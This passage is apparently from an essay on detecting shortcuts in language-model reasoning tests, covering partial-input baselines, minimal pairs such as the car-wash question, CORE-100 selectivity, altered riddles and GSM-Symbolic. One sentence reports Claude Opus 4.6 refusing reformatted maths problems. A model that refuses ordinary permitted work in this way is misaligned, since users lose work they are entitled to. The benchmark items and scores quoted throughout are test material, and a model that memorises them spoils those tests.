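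BERT still has the same weakness when trained in the ordinary way. *UNMASK* (2026) trained it three more times, and it averaged about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of item where the rule fails. Larger models did better, but unevenly. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 100% of the plain overlap traps right, 73.5% of those with an unbroken stretch and 80% of those with a complete clause. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, got 6% and 0.8% on the last two. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 96% of the plain overlap traps but only 54% of the items in which the hypothesis did follow, so much of its apparent resistance was a general tendency not to answer "true". An evaluator therefore needs scores both for items where the hypothesis follows and for items where it doesn't.

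### A statistic of the whole question

Hints such as "not" come from the habits of test writers, but a test can contain hints even if a computer generates every question at random. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "If smart, evil", and asks whether another statement follows. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand how to set BERT's internal numbers so that it solves every such puzzle of up to ten steps, so BERT could in principle do the reasoning.

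They generated the puzzles in two ways. In the first, a program picked facts and rules at random and then worked out whether the statement followed. In the second, it first decided which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle of this type. BERT trained on puzzles from the first method got 95.5% of new six-step puzzles from that method right, but only 57.3% of six-step puzzles from the second. BERT trained on puzzles from the second method scored 99% or more on new puzzles from that method, but between 53% and 69% on puzzles from the first that needed at least one step.

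One cue was the number of rules. Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "true" in puzzles with more rules. Among the puzzles from the first method, the statement was provable in 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set in which the number of rules, up to 80, didn't help predict the answer. On this set, BERT's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, so it had been using the number of rules, though this can't have been its only cue. Retraining on the balanced set raised its accuracy on the second method's six-step puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%.

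Balancing every such statistic is not feasible. In the first method's puzzles, the statement follows 91% of the time when a puzzle has 15 facts. This rises to 97.5% if the average length of the rules also falls in a narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 56 times as many puzzles to balance that one combination.

Recent language models are far better than earlier ones at short logical arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The models judged validity correctly 81.7% of the time on average, and six of them exceeded 95%. The researchers also scored the answers by whether they matched the believability of the conclusion, and on this measure the best models were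 close to chance. This is what we would expect if those models judged the form of the argument, and it counts against one obvious shortcut, accepting any conclusion that sounds true.

### Hiding part of the question

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline. The evaluator removes a part of the input that is needed to reason to the answer and measures how much of the score remains. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator might hide the question and show only the options.

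Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, audited 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, starting with the simplest rules. Always answering A scored 28.9%, and picking the option with the most words scored 30.1%. He suspected that the right options copied the wording of laws while the wrong ones were invented, so he searched 280,059 legal texts for the first twelve words of each option. In 19.6% of the questions, the search found exactly one option, which was correct 65% of the time. Ovcharov reports this as an accuracy of 12.8%, below chance, but that counts all the other questions as wrong. Guessing on those would raise the score to about 33%, higher than any of the simpler rules. His better reason for dropping the suspicion is that, in a small sample, models shown only the options did not do clearly better on questions with copied wording.

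The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time when the question was hidden and the options were shown in eight random orders. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 questions, while guessing would be expected to do this on less than one question in the whole exam. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. Two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", and only the first is a phrase in the Civil Code. A model that picks it may be using real legal knowledge, but it doesn't need to know the question.

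Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku had got right in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, a stronger model that was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%. A stronger model can therefore still find shortcuts in a test that passes this audit with a weaker one. A small model's score can also wrongly suggest a shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but only because it answered A on 92% of the questions. To correct for such habits, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a system that ignores the options' content would average exactly 25%.

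Instructions are another part that an evaluator can take away. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, did this with Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on records of people taking part in 160 psychology experiments. Its job is to predict what a participant will choose next, and it had done this better than the specialised models that psychologists build for individual tasks. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which it did best and changed the text it received in three ways:

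- They deleted the instructions and left the record of what happened in each round.
- They deleted everything except the keys that the participant had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the misleading order. When it saw only the key presses, it beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on surface statistics, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response.

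The result with only the key presses is the strongest evidence for this. With only the instructions removed, the record of the rounds still shows the possible choices and the points they earned, so a reader could work out much of the task from it. The order to output J is an odd test for a model that predicts people, because real participants were not following it and a model that did would predict them badly. Centaur made significantly better predictions with the original text than with any of the three altered versions, so although much of its success does not depend on the instructions, it does use some of what the full text contains.

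### Copying and recency

If a question mentions its own answer, a system may get it right by repeating something it has just read. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) includes a check for this in its questions about what people believe. One item reads "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red." The model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", and the answer is blue.

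A small model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.94 on a version of the test that mentioned only one colour, where copying that colour was enough. On items with two colours it scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from picking one at random, because it tended to follow another simple rule and name the cup's real colour. Anyone who had used only the one-colour version would have concluded that the model keeps track of beliefs about beliefs.

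The shortcut of repeating whatever came last, called recency, needs a different check. In another set of items, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Steele and colleagues put the two painters in random order and reported the accuracy for each order. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, got 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. Three models with 7 billion parameters got the items right in either order.

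### "None of the other answers"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, changed multiple-choice questions so that remembering the answer doesn't help. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right option. A system that has memorized the original answer can't find it in the list and has to rule out each of the other options. They tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows some of the English results, with the drop as a percentage of the original score.

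| Model | Original questions | "None of the other answers" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The average drop was 57%. DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, held up best. Llama-2-7B-Chat had nearly the same drop as o3-mini, but its score started close to guessing and had little room to fall, so the percentages are hard to compare without the scores.

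Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models had been recalling answers. But GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 9%, which suggests that something else also lowered its score. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that had only lost its remembered answers should not fall below that. The researchers note that "none of the others" is a common exam option but seldom the right one, so models may have learned to avoid it. A drop could therefore reflect both lost recall and avoidance of the phrase, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers also did not ask the models to reason step by step, which they note might change the results.

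Every altered question in their experiment had the same right answer, so a system that always chose "none" would have scored 100%. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) avoids this by mixing altered and unaltered questions. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage from an American court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asks what that case decided. Every question offers "none of these", but it is correct only in the 1,670 altered questions, where Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case. Six language models, running with little or no reasoning, picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Each wrongly chose "none" in less than 8% of the unaltered ones. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong option in 30% of the altered questions, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the unaltered ones.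 Counting both kinds of error shows whether a model detects that the answer is missing or just chooses "none" more often.

### Test questions in the training data

A model's training text may have included the test questions and their answers, which is called contamination. The model could then answer every question on the test from memory. Developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

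Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared MMLU with 950 university entrance questions that had never been public. The average drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, which fits the idea that models had seen more of MMLU. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so a gap of seven points is weak evidence. The 2025 paper also treats the comparison between original and translated questions as a sign of contamination, since models are less likely to have seen the translations. But the average drop was slightly larger for the translated questions in both sets, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Their later summary, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), calls the differences between languages minimal.

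Demir checked this more directly, using three altered versions of the court passages. One disguised the names and citations of cases, one contained only the citation, and one removed only the citation. The citation-only version measures how much a model can recall about a case, and the other two measure how well it does with fewer cues for recall. The models could recall much of the case law, but their answers did not depend on that recall.

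### What a failed audit does not show

A test fails an audit when a simple rule, or a model given only part of the input, scores well on it. Failing does not show that any particular model uses the shortcut. The 200 forms fail because the keyword rule gets 85% of them right, yet program B doesn't use the word. Demir's models could have recalled many of the cases and mostly read the passage instead. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* acknowledges Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 finding that sentence inference models can do well without the premise but still use it when they have it.

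The results of training a new classifier on part of the input are especially easy to misread. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone and found that those sentences contain enough cues to reach 71% accuracy. This does not show that the BERT they had trained on whole arguments used the same cues. The evidence that it probably did came from the mirrored test.

Showing that a model uses a shortcut takes evidence about the model's own answers. HANS tests models on sentence pairs for which the shortcut rule gives the wrong answer, and BERT's mistakes were the ones the rule would produce. Zhang and colleagues removed the cue, and BERT's accuracy fell.

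## Writing question pairs that a shortcut gets wrong

Suppose the travel office's inspector starts with a form from a 22-year-old student who qualifies for the pass. The inspector changes the year of birth on the form so that the applicant is now 32. The rule clerk refuses the pass, but the keyword clerk still grants it because the form contains the word "student". The inspector could instead keep the facts the same and change "student" to "enrolled at the city college". The applicant still qualifies, but the keyword clerk now refuses the pass.

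Each edited form is a discriminating item, a question on which deliberation and a particular shortcut lead to different answers. The original form and the one with the new year of birth also make a minimal pair, two questions that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer. An inspector needs both an edit that should change the answer and one that should not, because a clerk who grants every pass would be right about the reworded form, and a clerk who refuses any form that looks unfamiliar might be right about the 32-year-old.

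### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. His post spread quickly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, counted 943 comments on the forum Hacker News alone.

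The cue in this question is the short distance, since walking is usually the sensible way to travel 50 metres. The intermediate result is that the car has to be at the car wash. This isn't in the question, but anyone who thinks about what washing a car involves can work it out.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a service that gives access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did. The company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models chose it more often than that.

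Some models gave strange reasons for the right answer. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro wrote that walking burns calories, that people replace those calories with food, and that producing the food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument every time but concluded "walk".

### Removing the constraint

Any test that looked only at the answer would have counted Sonar's first "drive" as a success. Most right answers are harder to judge, because the reason behind them is not so obviously odd. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may choose "drive" after working out that the car has to be there, or because it favours driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive.

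The second question in a pair separates reasoning from a shortcut by removing the constraint, the unstated requirement that rules out the obvious answer. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead of to wash the car, the car can stay at home. A model that has worked out what the errand requires will now choose "walk", while a model that favours driving will still choose "drive".

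Li and colleagues call the version with the constraint Active and the version without it Removed. They ask both versions several times and record how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires, which is driving in this example. The share is pA for the Active version and pR for the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A model that always drives when the car has to be there and never drives when it doesn't has a selectivity of 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, and it follows from S:

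½ × (pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S) / 2

A model can err by missing the constraint, which happens in a fraction 1 − pA of Active trials, or by applying a constraint that isn't there, which happens in a fraction pR of Removed trials.

A system that always answers "drive" gets every Active question right and every Removed question wrong, so pA and pR are both 1, S is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. S is also 0 for a system that always answers "walk" and for one that tosses a coin, because the constraint doesn't affect their answers either. Error rates distinguish the three systems. The first never misses a constraint and always applies one that isn't there, the second does the reverse, and the coin-tosser makes each error half the time.

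Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 acted on 92% of the constraints that applied (pA = 0.916) and 31% of those that didn't (pR = 0.306). Its selectivity is therefore 0.610 and its balanced accuracy 0.805. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.000 and a pR of 0.184, which gives a selectivity of 0.816 and a balanced accuracy of 0.908.

A test with only Active questions measures pA, which exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the error rates, or (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2. The excess is (0.306 − 0.084) / 2 = 0.111 for GPT-5.4 and 0.092 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model missed constraints more often than it invented them, pA would instead be lower than its balanced accuracy.

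### CORE-100

Those figures come from CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios. Li and colleagues had a language model draft them, and then edited them under strict rules:

- The Active and Removed versions differ by one edit to one fact. The goal, the question and the two options stay the same.
- The versions differ in length by at most two words.
- The edit must reverse the action that people prefer, and people must clearly prefer one action in each version.
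- A third version adds a clause that states the prerequisite without naming the action. A fourth adds an irrelevant clause of the same length in the same place.
- The action that the constraint requires is sometimes option A and sometimes option B.

In one scenario, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp". The third version adds that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and the fourth adds that it has a light grey fabric cover.

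Twenty-two trained annotators checked 141 candidate scenarios. Five of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a scenario if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action in each version, two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed, and the raters found the text reasonably natural. They lowered the naturalness threshold from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale because even the unedited texts averaged just under 4.

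One hundred scenarios passed. Some of the others failed because their constraints were open to dispute. One depended on a jewellery shop not replacing watch batteries, but many do.

Li and colleagues set these rules before they queried any model. They finished the scenarios in three batches and stored a digital fingerprint of each batch before running a model on it, so nobody could drop a question unnoticed after seeing the answers. In July 2026 they asked each of ten models every version of the questions seven times, without extra instructions. The table shows six of the models and the imagined system that always chooses the constrained action.

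| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the constrained action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
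| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied a missing constraint more often than they overlooked a real one, so scores on the Active questions alone overstated every model's performance. Those scores also ranked the models differently from balanced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the Active questions but fourth on balanced accuracy, because it chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios. GPT-5.4 did this in 29 scenarios and followed the cue in both versions of another eight.

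Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity than the human raters' 0.867, and it may not be ahead, since its margin of error runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The human figure is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios, and any scenario on which people disagreed would have been dropped. A fairer comparison would use new raters.

The models missed constraints mostly in the 16 scenarios that resemble the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. There, they chose the right action in 73% of Active trials, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 did so in 47%. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

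In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at the company, says the car-wash question no longer catches models out because it is on Reddit and they have learned it. If so, that learning had not carried over to the tyre-shop question by July. Pairing questions also limits the damage from memorised answers, since a model that had only learned to answer "drive" would give the same answer to the gift-card question.

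Stating the prerequisite helped the models that had been missing it. It raised accuracy on Active questions more than the irrelevant clause did, by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. The irrelevant clause alone changed almost nothing. These models could evidently use the fact that a couch is too heavy to carry, but often didn't unless the question stated it.

High selectivity doesn't rule out a richer shortcut, such as associating couches with vans and lamps with walking. Li and colleagues therefore make claims only about what the models do, not how they do it.

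### Changing the distance

The constraint in the car-wash question is that the car has to get there, whether the car wash is 10 metres or 10 kilometres away. Changing the distance should therefore never change the answer. Li and colleagues used this to measure how much the distance cue and the constraint each contribute to the answer.

They used seven models that anyone can download, because the exact probability of each possible answer can be read from such models. Their score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "walk" and that of "drive". A score of zero means the two are equally likely, +5 means "walk" is about 150 times as likely, and a negative score means "drive" is more likely. They computed the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense for short distances and driving for longer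 ones.

If the constraint determined the decision, the coffee score would fall with distance while the car-wash score stayed constant below zero. If the constraint were one influence among several, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but be lower.

In all seven models the two curves had the same shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The constraint lowered the car-wash curve by between 2.0 and 10.1 on average, but this did not outweigh a short distance in six models, which preferred "walk" for every wording of the car-wash question at 100 metres. They switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

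| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Coffee: first distance with "drive" | Car wash: first distance with "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the exception and preferred "drive" at every distance, though its car-wash curve slopes like the others. It gets the question right because its curve starts low, and it barely prefers walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. The constraint lowers its curve by 2.5 on average, slightly less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, which still recommends walking to a car wash a kilometre away. The constraint has about the same effect on both models, but they differ in their baseline preference for walking. Someone who had asked only the car-wash question would have concluded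 that GPT-OSS-120B reasons about the constraint and Qwen3-32B doesn't.

A sloping curve doesn't by itself show that a model is using a shortcut. A careful person might be more confident about driving at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres, because a long distance is a second reason to drive. The stronger evidence against the other six models is that a short distance outweighs a requirement that should settle the matter. The method is also limited because it reads the probabilities before the model has written anything. In Wunderlich's test, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" only once in ten runs.

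Li and colleagues ran similar sweeps on six of the models with other cues. One varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, and another varied how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had the same shape, but here the constraint affected the answers so strongly that most models were right at every value. A model can therefore answer correctly across a series of such edits while the cue still influences its answer.

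Two further sweeps were useless. One varied the time a person would save by moving a very heavy object without help. The answer should have changed in the control condition, but no model's preference ever did, so there was no curve to compare the other condition with. The second asked about a tyre repair and varied the name of a nearby shop so that it sounded more and more related to cars. The final name described a full-service petrol station with a car care centre, which might well be able to repair a tyre.

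To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues also wrote HOB, a broader set of 500 prompts that combines four cues, such as closeness and low cost, with five kinds of constraint. The constraints include objects that have to be present, tools that can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot, and steps that aren't possible yet, such as visiting a closed shop. Fourteen models got 84.2% of the prompts with a constraint right, but 61.5% of those in which an object had to be present. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the cue and kept the constraint the same. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

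### Fixes and tests without a control

Jo's study of the car-wash question tested which instructions would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer it correctly, with 20 trials for each set. Without instructions, the model never chose the correct answer, "drive", and telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo had it answer in four steps that job applicants learn for interviews (situation, task, action and result), it chose "drive" in 17 trials. When Jo instead gave it a profile of the user, which mentioned that her car was parked in the driveway, it was right in only six. With the steps, the profile and some further background, it was right in all 20.

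Jo attributes the improvement to the second step, which requires the model to write down the task. In all 17 successes with the four-step prompt, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it was about getting the person there. This pattern is better evidence than the score because it suggests that the model found the intermediate result before it answered.

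In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the four steps were part of the long instructions for a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Those instructions also told it to lead with specifics. In one case it opened with the short answer "Walk" and then worked through all four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there.

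Neither study includes a question in which walking is right, so we don't know whether a model given the prompt that scored 100 out of 100 would also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card. A prompt that makes a model think about requirements may also make it infer requirements that don't exist.

Li and colleagues tested this possibility on CORE-100 with four models and three general prompts. The first prompt asked the model to think step by step, the second asked it to list the conditions that the goal requires, and the third, which is close to Jo's method, asked it to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity. This was the third prompt with DeepSeek R1, which was already among the best models and gained 0.041. A fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It hardly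 changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active questions but made the model apply missing constraints far more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Scores that mix both kinds of question can mislead too. On HOB, an instruction to list the conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from prompts without a constraint. On prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret because the same instruction improved its performance on both kinds of question in HOB but lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.044. The two sets differ in format, scoring and construction, and Li and colleagues could not say which difference was responsible.

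*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 trick questions like the car wash one. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing, and another whether to look up a fix online or phone the provider when the internet is down. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3% with extended reasoning and 77.3% without it. GPT-5.4 gained a similar three points from extended reasoning. But a model that had learned to distrust the obvious option would also do very well, because that option is always wrong.

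Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions to make a strong model fail and kept the ones it failed. Recognising the problem was often not enough. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, went along with the request in 86% of the cases in which it had noticed that something was wrong.

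### Riddles without a trick

Another way to write pairs is to edit famous puzzles or classic medical-ethics cases, because a model has probably learned the standard answer. An edit can make that answer wrong while the text still looks like the original. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday.

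They gave both versions to nine models ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. None of the models could reason at length before answering. They also gave 100 people three genuine and three altered riddles each, to answer on paper without a time limit.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
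| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

People and models tended to make opposite mistakes. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one. When people got a genuine riddle wrong, they had taken it literally 57.6% of the time. If Fascendini and colleagues had used only genuine riddles, the models would have looked like much better reasoners than people, while using only altered riddles would have made them look much worse.

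To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that many of the right answers came from memory. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right, so a model can evidently memorize a riddle without giving its stock answer to the altered version.

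One objection is that the models were sensible to look for a trick, since almost every text that reads like a riddle has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still didn't check whether this approach suited the question.

The researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they could recite. This makes the gap between people and models on genuine riddles hard to interpret, though it matters less for the altered ones. The sorting into tricks and literal readings is also imperfect. In five of the 30 pairs, the official answer to the genuine riddle is literal, and one altered question, which asks whether someone can spell "that" without any T's, still depends on noticing a play on words.

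### Edits that should change nothing

The best-known tests that edit a question without changing the reasoning it requires use school math. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by taking problems from GSM8K, a collection of children's word problems, and turning them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A new name doesn't affect the answer, and a new number changes the answer but not the steps needed to reach it. A model that has learned how to solve such problems should do equally well on every version.

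Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted sentences that sound relevant but aren't. Suppose Omar picks 30 apples on Friday and 20 on Saturday, five of which are rather small. How many apples does he have? Size doesn't affect the total of 50, but a solver that subtracts whenever a sentence mentions a smaller group would answer 45. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

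The general conclusion has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open models on the main set, in which only names and numbers change. Using statistics that account for differences in question difficulty, they found a significant change in performance in only eight models under the original prompt format. They also found that the numbers in the new problems tended to be larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model could do worse on the new problems even if it had solved the originals by reasoning. Of the eight models, some lost track of which number belonged to what, and others were weak at arithmetic.

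Most edits of this kind have little effect on stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of edit, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, which gives a curve for each model instead of a single drop in accuracy. Distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Changes of wording and format had little effect on the stronger models, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

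Some recent models have little trouble even with competition mathematics when the format of the text is altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 kinds of alteration to problems from AIME, an American contest for school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost far more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused the altered prompts.

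Accuracy depended on the layout of the text. With one winding arrangement of the letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% of the problems right when the text ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the text. A drop on this test can therefore mean that a model took a shortcut by relying on the familiar look of the problem, but it can also mean that the model couldn't decipher the question or refused to answer.

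### Faults in the pairs

GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers change a question's difficulty as well as the thing the edit was meant to change. Question writers can check difficulty directly, for instance by comparing the size of the numbers and the number of steps in both versions. The inserted sentences raise a similar problem because they also make a question longer. CORE-100 therefore includes the clause about the couch's grey cover. Without it, nobody could tell whether a model responded to what the added clause said or only to the fact that a clause was added.

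Li and colleagues found the same fault in their own earlier set, HOB. In one pair, a person wants a clean car before a road trip in the first version and needs a gift card from the counter for a friend's birthday in the second. The versions in each pair differ in length by 10.2 words on average, and only four of 100 audited pairs met the standard that the researchers later set for CORE-100. The models averaged 73.9% accuracy on the prompts without a constraint, about ten points lower than on the prompts with one. The models may be inventing constraints, but the gap could also come from the birthday, the counter or the extra words. Another HOB variant was meant to state the constraint outright, but it asks how to get the car to the car wash, which is a different question and gives the answer away.

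An edit may also leave more than one defensible answer. In an altered version of the cowboy riddle, the man arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday after one night. The dates make sense without any trick, but a horse named Sunday would also explain them. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept a single answer per question, but after seeing such replies they decided to accept any that made sense. They report the results under both rules, and the main pattern is the same. CORE-100 avoided most of these disputes by asking people first and leaving out scenarios they disagreed on.

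Poor scoring can spoil a good question pair. Jo first had a program search the replies for the words "walk" and "drive". Most replies discussed both, so the program classed them all as unclear and every prompt scored 0%. A forced choice between two options solves this but is less like a normal conversation.

Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers, and this judge can make mistakes if it is told what each question tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 for which they already knew the right grade. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 correctly. When it also saw a note about the constraint, written for the Active version, it still graded every answer correctly on questions where the constraint held, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. It had applied the constraint where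 it no longer held, which is the error the pairs are designed to detect. A researcher who trusted its grades would have wrongly concluded that almost every model made that error.

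## Making the problems longer and deeper

Editing a question tests for a cue that the tester already suspects. A tester with no particular cue in mind can make the problem bigger instead. As problems grow, stored answers run out, as in Levesque's Summation Room, while a general procedure still works but takes more steps. A sharp drop in accuracy beyond some size therefore suggests that the system relied on stored answers. But longer calculations also leave more room for error, so even a system that follows the right procedure will do worse on them.

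### Matching fragments

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), written before reasoning models existed, Dziri, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on about 1.8 million multiplications of small numbers. It then got nearly all new multiplications of the same sizes right but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps didn't help, and neither did training it on questions and answers for far longer, at a cost of $50,000.

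Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a network of steps to find out what GPT-3 had learned. A fragment consists of one step and everything that feeds into it. Fragments from questions a model got right had appeared in its training data much more often than fragments from questions it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models were matching stored fragments, not applying a method. This evidence is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier.

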